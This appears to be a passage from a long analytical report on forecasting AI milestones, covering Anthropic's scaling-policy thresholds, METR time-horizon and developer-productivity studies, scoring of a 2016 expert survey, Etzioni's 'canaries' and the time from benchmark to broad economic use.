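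METR instead based its conclusion on its own tests and on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been public for months without automating any field of research. The second reason is good evidence, but it isn't available when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

### "Cannot rule out" and "has been shown"

Anthropic made its first major use of its rule for unclear cases in May 2025. According to its *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold for biological weapons, meaning that the model could significantly help people with only basic technical training.

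In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with help from the model and some with only the internet. *Claude 4*, a technical primer on the models, gives average scores of 63% with Opus 4 and 25% without it. The ratio was 2.53, close to the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic had set. Each average had a margin of 13 points either way, so the ratio at the extremes could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3:

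lowest ratio = (63 − 13) ÷ (25 + 13) ≈ 1.3

highest ratio = (63 + 13) ÷ (25 − 13) ≈ 6.3

This result did not show whether Opus 4 was dangerous. Anthropic's policy required proof that the capability was absent before a model could be released with ordinary safeguards, so Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model with a ratio of 1.70, stayed at ASL-2. If the policy had required stronger safeguards only after the capability was proven, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 with ordinary ones.

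In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" biological capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

A "cannot rule out" trigger gives more lead time but causes more false alarms. May 2025 is when Anthropic lost confidence that its model lacked the capability, so it is a mistake to cite it as the month when AI became able to help amateurs make biological weapons. By April 2026, *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview system card, listed the threshold for known weapons as likely crossed. If that is right, the precaution gave Anthropic up to eleven months to improve its safeguards before they were clearly needed.

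However, a company's precautions do not easily persuade outsiders. Anthropic (2026) had hoped that reaching a threshold would help convince governments and other companies to act, but found that its uncertainty made "a weak external case".

### The rewritten threshold

In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic wrote that models in the near future could cross the entry-level researcher threshold "with high probability". Nineteen days later, on 24 February 2026, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

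By July 2026, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model would meet the new threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold would also be met if the pace of AI progress doubled and automated research was a plausible reason for much of the increase.

Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, making AI development 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective. Doubling that pace would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective in a year. According to hugobowne, in *Autonomy Threat Models*, Anthropic does not expect even a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity to double the pace of progress, because of diminishing returns. The median estimate in the Opus 4.6 survey was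 that the model doubled productivity.

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the new threshold, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. According to SiliconANGLE, the company reached the same conclusion in its August 2026 risk report, with even less confidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company was seeing signs of acceleration in automated research.

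Critics accuse Anthropic of changing its thresholds after the fact. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) expects any leading laboratory to change or otherwise ignore a threshold that its model crosses in an apparently harmless way. He argues that companies should honour thresholds even when they think a case should not count. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. To cross it, a model now has to substitute for scarce world-leading specialists, whereas before it only had to give significant help. Anthropic said the new wording tracked the real danger better, but Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called it "another weakening".

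Anthropic gave several reasons for the February rewrite. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but testing methods could not establish whether the models had passed them. Governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

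These are good reasons to change what a company promises to do at a threshold, but weaker reasons to raise the threshold itself, especially when the company has just predicted that the next models would cross it. A threshold that is hard to measure needs a better test, and "double the pace of progress" is hardly easier to measure than "replace a junior researcher". According to the new policy, it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds", which is what the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint had been.

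Anthropic did not use the change to avoid the main work that crossing the old threshold would have required. It had already written a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and the new policy requires regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. But it no longer promises to meet its recommendations for the industry in full if its competitors do not.

### Time horizons

METR has a measure that gives results in hours, which makes it easier to compare with the checkpoint. It times skilled people on a range of software tasks, from a few seconds to many hours long, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

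chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, that chance is 50%, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. It measures how difficult the tasks are for people, not how long the model works.

In early 2025 the longest horizon was a little under an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. Later models made the problem worse, and by the spring of 2026 the 50% horizon was no longer a reliable way to compare the best systems.

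A horizon of 14.5 hours does not mean that a model can be left alone with two days' work. At 80% success, the horizon of the best public models was only a little over an hour. Putting one hour into the formula gives b ≈ 0.52, and from this we can estimate how often Opus 4.6 would succeed across the checkpoint's range:

| Time a person needs | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 74% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
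| 8 hours | 58% |

By this measure, Opus 4.6 could do most two-to-eight-hour tasks, although it had narrowly missed the threshold on Anthropic's own test. The checkpoint refers to "a wide range" of tasks, which is too vague to determine which result counts.

### Does it make programmers faster?

METR also ran the best-known experiment on whether these abilities help working programmers. In the first half of 2025, it asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers predicted that AI would make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. But they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

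The developers had worked on their projects for years, so they had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would, and they used tools from early 2025. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been small. The error in the developers' own estimates was much larger. METR cites this experience as a reason it distrusts staff surveys about what AI can do, including the one Anthropic used for Opus 4.6.

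METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither result was statistically significant. METR thought the real gain was probably bigger, because some developers had refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and others had held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

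Another METR study helps explain why high benchmark scores did not translate directly into faster work. In early 2026, METR asked people who maintain projects used in SWE-bench to review AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of these changes, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human fixes. A change can pass the tests and still be badly written or break something else. The comparison is a little harsh on the AI, which could not revise its changes after feedback as a human contributor could.

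### Research inside OpenAI

The most direct evidence on automated research comes from the companies' own staff. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met this goal. OpenAI used the term "research intern" for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

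By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this does not mean 3.1 times as much research. People had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI also reported in September that agents' success rates had generally risen between January and July. Its November 2026 follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October agents completed with no help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

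METR's curve for Opus 4.6, an older model from another company, gives a higher estimate of 66% to 74% for tasks of this length. The comparison is rough, but a higher estimate is expected because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a researcher's request may leave out much of what the agent needs to know. For its September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and estimated how long each task would take a person. If the November figures are based on similar estimates, the rise since March is probably more reliable than the exact level.

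By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its own software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Neither figure measures how much faster research is going, because people still choose the projects and judge the results, and computing power limits how many experiments they can run.

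### The five dates

The dates below are for software tasks that take people two to eight hours. The demonstration date is when Opus 4 passed one of the checkpoint's two tests. The benchmark date is inferred from Mythos Preview's score, because Anthropic never announced a date. The date of first paid use is when Opus 4 went on sale. Broad use means that at least half of programmers use AI as an assistant. Its date comes from Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, in which about half of professional developers reported using AI tools every day, though most of them were probably using the tools for much shorter tasks. The last row would be blank if it required AI to complete a tenth of these longer tasks without help, because nobody measures that across the whole profession.

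| Date | Software tasks |
|---|---|
| Declared | October 2024 |
| Demonstrated | May 2025 |
| Benchmark passed | By April 2026 (estimate) |
| First paid use | May 2025 |
| Broad use | By 2025 (as an assistant) |

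## Two published lists of milestones and how they scored

A list of milestones published in full gives a fairer sample than the seven famous cases, because its makers cannot quietly drop the items that turn out badly. Two such lists are old enough to score. One has 32 tasks, with dates from the 2016 survey of researchers that supplied the standard definition of "feasible". The other has four warning signs that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published in 2020 without dates.

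### Scoring the 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 answered. A random group of at least 24 respondents considered each task. Some estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

In February 2023 Levermore compared the median answers with events. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had happened, against about 9 that the researchers had expected by then. He also calculated a Brier score, which measures how far each probability was from what happened:

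penalty = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Levermore used each task's probability at five and a half years after the survey, because a laboratory might take another year to build something feasible. He rounded each probability down to 10%, 50% or 90%, and used 10% for anything below 10%. The table shows five of the tasks.

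| Task | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Probability used | Happened? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Fold laundry like a clothing-store employee | 2, 5.5, 10 | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| Translate like a fluent amateur | 3, 7, 15 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Write simple Python programs | 3, 10, 20 | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 15, 35, 55 | 10% | No | 0.01 |

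Over the whole list, 19 tasks had a penalty of 0.01, seven had 0.25 and six had 0.81:

Brier score = (19 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.81) ÷ 32 ≈ 0.21

The six largest penalties account for 71% of the total. All six were for tasks that AI accomplished sooner than the researchers had thought likely, and most involved language, such as transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions.

### The right number of tasks, but which ones?

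Levermore concluded that the researchers had done fairly well. The score got worse when he multiplied or divided the time to each predicted date by 1.5. It also worsened, to 0.31, when he shuffled the dates randomly among the tasks, which he took as some evidence that the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest.

The shuffle is weaker evidence than it looks, because Levermore did it only once and got an unlucky draw. The average score over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine would do at least as well as the researchers. Someone who expected nine tasks to happen, but had no idea which, could have given every task a 28% chance and scored 0.22. The researchers were therefore good at predicting how many tasks would happen but barely better than chance at predicting which ones. Levermore acknowledges that his rounding may have hidden a little of their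 skill.

He also cautions that he counted only achievements that laboratories had made public, that some of his rulings were subjective, and that his 90% confidence interval for the number of tasks achieved ran from 7 to 15. He doubts that accuracy over a few years is much evidence that forecasts for later decades will be accurate.

One disputed milestone required a program to beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft II at least half the time. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players but below the very best. Levermore first counted the milestone as achieved, then changed his mind. The ruling depends on whether "the best" means professionals in general or only the few at the top.

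Another dispute was over whether AI could write a high school history essay that would get high marks. Levermore said no, because he could not find a case of ChatGPT doing so. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, said yes. Changing this ruling raises the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24, close to what a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time.

Later surveys tried to make such rulings easier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports on a 2019 survey that asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", which outsiders can check more easily than whether it was feasible. It also reports that the median forecast for an AI-written bestseller had moved from 2059 to 2034 in about three years.

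### Predicting things that had already happened

A repeat of the survey in the summer of 2022 casts more doubt on the researchers' success. Alexander points out that they expected AI to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019. They also expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2025, which he says it achieved in 2021.

The organisers had kept these tasks to compare the two surveys, and some respondents may have assumed that a question about the future must be about something harder than AI could already do. But that assumption does not explain the answers about tasks AI had not yet achieved. ChatGPT came out about three months later and, according to Alexander's judges, achieved five of those tasks, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

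Alexander suggests that people asked when AI will do something tend to pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. If a hard but possible task always seems six years away, people will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. The typical date became three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which partly fits this pattern. On this account, the good result from 2016 was partly luck.

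The wording of the questions also had a large effect, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view. When asked in what year AI would have an even chance of composing a top-40 hit, they gave one within ten years, but when asked how likely this was within ten years, they said 27.5%. They expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 45 years, but not to be able to do every occupation for about 122 years.

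Researchers responded to ChatGPT by expecting milestones sooner. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their expected dates for 32 tasks were on average one year earlier than those given for the same tasks in 2022.

### The survey's tasks in December 2026

Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2051, and only a 10% chance by 2031. AI systems won olympiad gold in 2025 and have since proved much harder theorems, so matching the best Putnam entrants was almost certainly feasible by 2026, about 25 years before the even-chance date.

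The list also included a harder mathematical task, which was to think of publishable theorems and prove them, routinely and autonomously. The median forecast was 2066. AI can now prove theorems good enough for the best journals, about 40 years early, but its best-known results have answered questions that people posed, so the full task is still open.

The forecast for translation was good. The median forecast date was 2023, and by November 2025 the best systems matched professionals in most of the languages tested. The survey's milestone was only to match an amateur, so they probably reached it sooner.

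Folding laundry missed its median date of around the end of 2021, and Alexander still listed it as undone in June 2023. Robots have since folded clothes in demonstrations, but the survey required them to be as good and as fast as a typical store employee, and no standard test measures that. If robots still can't do it, the task has also missed its 90% date.

The researchers expected robots to fold laundry about 30 years before AI could match the best Putnam entrants. A government that had used the list to decide which jobs to worry about first would have considered jobs in shops before jobs in universities.

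### Etzioni's "canaries"

Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, was tired of untestable arguments about superintelligence. In February 2020 he published an article in *MIT Technology Review* naming four "canaries", milestones that would warn that human-level AI was approaching if AI reached them. The table lists them in roughly the order in which AI has been reaching them.

| Sign | Position in December 2026 |
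|---|---|
| A substantive dialogue on a rich topic | Reached between late 2022 and early 2023 |
| Human-level driving | Reached inside limited areas, but not in general |
| Machines that formulate their own learning problems | Partly reached |
| AI doctors | Not reached |

He left out games because he thought AI wins at them were mostly the work of people. He credited AlphaGo's win to the team at DeepMind, who had framed the problem and designed the solution. He also left out the Turing test, arguing that a machine able to pass it would already have human-level intelligence, so the warning would come too late.

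Etzioni wrote that once a sign appeared, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, objected in a line-by-line reply, *Response to Oren Etzioni*. He agreed that the signs were informative, so he expected human-level AI to be close by the time they appeared. He argued that preparing for it might take many years, so the work had to start earlier. He compared waiting for the signs to refusing to fund disease control until a local epidemic had begun.

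### Dialogue and the Winograd schemas

To show how far AI was from holding a dialogue, Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa replied, "I don't know that one." Etzioni took this as evidence that Alexa could not tell whether "it" meant the trophy or the carry-on.

He had adapted the sentence from a Winograd schema, a kind of puzzle that Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 as a better test than Turing's. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" means the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. People see this immediately, apparently by using common sense about objects. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a program that guesses gets half right.

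According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), the best program at the only contest, in 2016, scored 58% on a related set of pronoun problems. In May 2019 a system that Kocijan had helped to build as a graduate student reached 72.5% on the main collection of schemas. By November, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues at Etzioni's own institute had raised the record to 90.1% (*WinoGrande*, 2019). Three months before Etzioni's article appeared, his colleagues had nearly solved the kind of problem he used to show how little machines understood. Alexa, a consumer product, was a poor guide because it lagged well behind the best research.

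Sakaguchi and colleagues doubted that their system had common sense. About 13% of the original problems contained associations that gave away the answer. For example, people often repair roofs but rarely repair fallen trees. The researchers therefore wrote about 44,000 new problems and removed those that a simple program could answer from statistical patterns. On the harder test set, the best systems scored 59% to 79%, depending on how much training data they had, while people scored 94%.

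Douglas Hofstadter, who has written widely about the mind, had predicted this in February 2011. In an email to Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, he warned that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, conclude that Hofstadter was right, and that solving the schemas does not show that a machine has common sense.

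But the technique was much less narrow than Hofstadter had feared. The winning systems were language models that had first learned from huge amounts of ordinary text and then practised on similar puzzles. The same kind of learning from text also produced ChatGPT three years later. The 2019 result therefore didn't show that machines had common sense, but it was an early sign of what language models would soon do.

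### ChatGPT and the Turing test

In an October 2020 interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, Etzioni said that the canaries had not yet fallen. He compared the excitement over GPT-3, the predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, to the excitement over a theorem-proving program of the 1950s. He also denied that GPT-3 could understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old can.

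ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022 and could discuss almost any subject, though it made many mistakes. The sign had certainly appeared by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, about three years after Etzioni's article. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so dialogue went from demonstration to mass use faster than any other capability covered here. ChatGPT was free, it ran on devices people already owned, and a bad answer usually did them little harm.

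AI passed the Turing test soon afterwards. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, ran a series of experiments in which people chatted by text and tried to identify the machine. The table shows how often judges in the first two experiments took each participant for a person.

| | *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) | *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) |
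|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 49.7% (best prompt) | 54% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 22% | 22% |

The second title overstates the result, since judges still recognised real people as human more often than GPT-4. In 2025 Jones and Bergen used a harder version, closer to Turing's original, in which each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time and had to tell them apart. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human personality. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the work has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

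This did not mean that human-level AI had arrived, as Etzioni's account implied it would, because the conversations were short and judges relied largely on manner. In the 2023 experiment, 35% of the reasons judges gave concerned linguistic style and 27% social and emotional traits. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans*, Jones said that with the right prompts, models can match people's tone, directness, humour and fallibility.

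Etzioni had anticipated part of this problem. He told Stanford that the test as usually run measured gullibility, and that he would start by having the machine take the SAT, the American college admission test, including the essays. The SAT tests knowledge better than small talk does, but GPT-4 did well on it in 2023, so a machine would probably have passed even his stricter version before reaching human-level AI.

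### Machines that choose what to learn

Etzioni told Stanford that the most interesting sign was a program that could formulate its own learning problems by deciding what to learn, labeling the data and defining success. In 2020 people did all of this, and the machine did only what he called the "last mile" of finding patterns. Kokotajlo agreed that such a program was unlikely within ten years.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested a large part of this skill. They gave AI models eight machine learning problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent, the same one every time, wrote the code. At least two human experts attempted each problem in the same way, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the better attempt as the standard. They then compared how much computing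 each side needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needed ÷ computing the model needed

If the expert needed 40 hours on a chip and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

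This does not fully meet Etzioni's description, because Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems and a clear way to score the answers. When they withheld the scoring method in a further test on four of the problems, the models built their own tests of success in almost every attempt, which is close to what Etzioni described. But the models did less well. The multiplier for an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop.

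Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. An AI classifier examined 540 of the models' final answers and found none with a component that was new to the literature. It found no new components in the human experts' answers either, so the problems may simply have rewarded skilful use of known methods.

Choosing a worthwhile problem is a separate skill, and models are weaker at it. Anthropic tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asking them to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. People still usually decide what is worth learning, so this sign has only partly appeared, but models are much closer to it than Etzioni or Kokotajlo expected by now.

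### Driving, doctors and "ample time"

Etzioni said he would count the driving milestone as met only when cars reached human level. Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the areas they serve, but they cannot drive everywhere a person can. AI doctors are further away. Etzioni wanted a system that could interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. So far, Google's AMIE has only interviewed patients and suggested plans, with a doctor watching.

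Dialogue, which he listed last, was therefore the first sign to appear clearly. He had expected all four signs to appear before a machine passed the Turing test, but a machine passed a version of it while two signs were incomplete and another had not appeared.

This order matters for Etzioni's claim about time. When his article came out, Englander (2020) noted in *New article from Oren Etzioni* that practical self-driving cars and AI doctors would require solutions to limited versions of the AI safety problem. If so, some of the preparation would happen before the signs appeared. That was roughly true of Waymo, which could not carry passengers until its cars were reliable. But companies could release chatbots that made frequent mistakes, so the first sign to appear required the least preparation.

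Nobody knows yet whether there was enough time, because that depends on when human-level AI arrives. But four years after ChatGPT, companies are still deciding where the red lines should be. Anthropic, for example, has rewritten its threshold for automated research.

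## How long the gaps were and why they differ

The famous milestones took from three months to 72 years to go from declaration to benchmark, and the time from benchmark to use varied just as much. The table lists the cases in order of declaration, with separate rows for chess and Go.

| Case | Declared | Demonstrated | Benchmark passed | First paid use | Broad use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Jan 1954 | Jan 1954 | By Nov 2025 | By 1964 | About 2010 |
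| Chess | Nov 1957 | May 1997 | May 1997 | By Dec 2006 | 2000s |
| Go | July 1997 | March 2016 | March 2016 | 2017 | About 2020 |
| Driving | Oct 2000 | Oct 2005 | Nov 2007 | Oct 2020 | |
| Radiology | Late 2016 | Nov 2017 | By 2026 (mammograms) | By April 2021 | |
| Mathematics | 2019 | July 2025 | July 2025 | By Jan 2026 | By Aug 2026 (assistant) |
| Bar exam | Dec 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 | By March 2023 | By 2026 (assistant) |
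| Software | Oct 2024 | May 2025 | By April 2026 | May 2025 | By 2025 (assistant) |

The gaps in the next table are approximate because many of the dates are estimates or latest possible dates. A minus sign means use came before the benchmark, and "open" means broad use has not happened yet.

| Case | Declaration to benchmark | Benchmark to first paid use | Benchmark to broad use |
|---|---|---|---|
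| Translation | 72 years | −61 years | −15 years |
| Chess | 39 years | Up to 10 years | 3 to 13 years |
| Go | 19 years | 1 year | 4 years |
| Driving | 7 years | 13 years | Open after 19 years |
| Radiology | Up to 10 years | −5 years | Open |
| Mathematics | 6 years | Up to 6 months | Up to 13 months |
| Bar exam | 3 months | About zero | About 3 years |
| Software | 18 months | −11 months | Negative, by some months |

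AI came into use before it reached the milestone where customers needed less capability than the benchmark tested. Swedish clinics, for instance, could use AI to sort mammograms before it matched a radiologist, because radiologists still read every scan.

### Are the gaps shrinking?

AI took between 7 and 72 years to reach the benchmarks for milestones declared by 2000, and six years or less for those declared since 2019. The table includes only milestones that AI has already reached, so it leaves out any declared in 2022 that will take more than four years.

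If each milestone were equally likely to be reached at any time between its declaration and December 2026, the gap would on average be half the time available. The three recent gaps took up about 80% (mathematics), 6% (the bar exam) and 69% (software) of that time, an average of 52%. The cut-off alone could therefore explain why they are so short. AI may well be reaching milestones faster than it used to, as the mathematical results of 2026 suggest, but three cases are too few to show it.

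The gap from benchmark to broad use also looks shorter in the three recent cases, mathematics, law and software, where broad use means AI that assists people. In driving and radiology it means AI that replaces them, and by that stricter standard the gap would still be open in all five fields. The three recent cases also depend on the same general-purpose language models from the same few companies, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

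### The cost of mistakes and of finding them

A small error rate can be harmless in one field and ruinous in another. Put the cost of a road death at $10 million, for illustration. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the deaths caused by a car as safe as the average human driver would cost:

(1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) × $10,000,000 ≈ $0.11 per mile

If a driverless car were 100 times as deadly as a human-driven one, the deaths would cost about $11 per mile, far more than the car could save in drivers' wages. Developers spent much of the 13-year wait for driverless taxis reducing errors that were too rare for DARPA's races to reveal. By contrast, a clumsy translation of a web page usually wastes only a few seconds of the reader's time.

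Frequent mistakes matter less when answers are easy to check. OpenAI fully solved about 6% of the open mathematics problems it tried. If a system with that success rate answered every problem, a referee who spent a month on each answer would need almost a year and a half, on average, to find one correct solution. Proof-checking software could find it with almost no effort. Programmers can run automatic tests, which catch many faults but not all. Lawyers can look up a citation in minutes but need much longer to judge an argument. A passenger in a self-driving taxi can't check the driving before the car moves.

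### Narrow tests, law and hardware

The Go match tested the whole activity, and players were learning from superhuman programs about a year later. CheXNet's test and the bar exam each covered only a small part of a job. A narrow test mainly misleads people about whether software can replace workers, since software that does a third of a job can help with that third immediately.

Law has a similar effect. American courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it, and public insurers pay for a scan only if a doctor does the final reading. Both rules allow AI as an assistant but keep a person in the job however good the software becomes. A driverless taxi has no driver to take responsibility, so regulators have to approve the service itself, and they can stop a whole fleet, as California did with Cruise.

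Hardware has slowed automated driving more than any other case. Automating a tenth of American driving would require about five million driverless cars, and companies have to build, charge, clean and repair each one. Uber has warned that robotaxis could mean less work for many drivers, but only "over the long run", according to The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026).

Software spreads much faster when customers already own the device it runs on. Google Translate and ChatGPT reached people through web pages and phones. Chess players had to wait longer, because Deep Blue was a single specialised machine and programs for ordinary computers took years to match it. Hospitals already had scanners and digital images when CheXNet appeared, so a lack of hardware cannot explain why radiologists kept their jobs.

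### Electric motors and personal computers

Even with the right equipment, an organisation may have to rearrange its work before it benefits. The economic historian Paul David argued this about electricity in a 1990 paper. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) draws on his argument to distinguish two gains.

Older factories used belts and shafts to carry power from an engine to the machines. When owners replaced the belts with a generator, wires and electric motors, they saved energy without changing anything else. They could also gain by arranging the factory around the order of the work, because machines no longer had to stand where a belt could reach them. That meant redesigning buildings and jobs, which helps explain why productivity gains followed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades.

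Computers also took a long time to raise productivity. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an analysis by Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs. Counting from the launch of the personal computer in 1981, Peng found a slight drag on productivity for the first four years and no statistically significant gain until after the eighth. The effect peaked in year 12, at roughly 0.6 percentage points.

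Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, because productivity dips before it rises. A company first pays people to redesign procedures, clean up data and retrain staff. Official statistics count these workers' hours as input but mostly omit the value of what they build, so measured productivity falls, then recovers when the new procedures start to raise output. Goldman estimates that every dollar spent on computer hardware required at least $1.70 for software, data and reorganisation. The industries that spent most on redesigning work gained most, and they were often not the earliest adopters.

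If AI follows the same curve from ChatGPT's release in 2022, clear gains will appear around 2030 and peak around 2034. But that curve comes from a single technology, and not every cause of its delay applies to AI. Many uses of computers became valuable only once enough people were online, and ChatGPT's users already were. Other factors could make AI's gains take longer. Peng finds that companies are increasing their spending on reorganisation more slowly than they did in the 1990s, though the statistics may miss some of this spending.

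### Feasible but not worthwhile

A company may also be able to automate a task and find that it would lose money by doing so. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarises a study of computer vision, gives the example of a small bakery where five bakers earn $48,000 a year each. Checking the quality of food makes up about 6% of their work, so a system that took over all of it would save:

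5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year

Each baker accounts for $2,880 of that. A system costing $100,000 a year would therefore pay for itself only in a bakery with at least 35 bakers.

The researchers identified 414 tasks in the American economy that computer vision could take over in some way. They asked people who do these tasks how accurate a system would have to be, then estimated what it would cost to build one. Automation was technically feasible for 80% of the tasks, but the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the pay. Even a company with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If suppliers served whole industries at competitive prices, the worthwhile share would rise to as much as 88%, even with no improvement in the systems' capabilities.

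Language models are probably closer to the 88% than the 23%. Much of the cost in the study came from adapting a vision system to each new use, whereas a customer can often adapt a language model by describing the task in plain words. Companies also already sell the same models as a service to every industry. But someone still has to connect the model to a company's records and decide what it may do with them, so adapting it still costs money.

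### Tests based on paid work

OpenAI introduced GDPval on 25 September 2025 to measure how well AI does economically valuable work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in nine sectors, each of which makes up more than 5% of American GDP, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Each occupation has 30 tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and the average task takes a professional about seven hours. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better or declare a tie.

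*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%. Hundreds of experts had put a great deal of work into the benchmark, and it was close to its ceiling in less than five months.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that GDPval fell short as a leading indicator of automation, because models had matched experts while AI's economic effects "remain muted". It says benchmarks in general have this problem because developers want tests they can run quickly and often, which restricts them to tidy tasks with a clear end. Each GDPval task comes with exactly the information it needs and requires one finished answer, whereas an employee has to find the right files among many irrelevant ones, work out what a client wants and revise the result. GDPval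 also covers only 47.8% of work activities, according to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, though that is the most of any benchmark examined.

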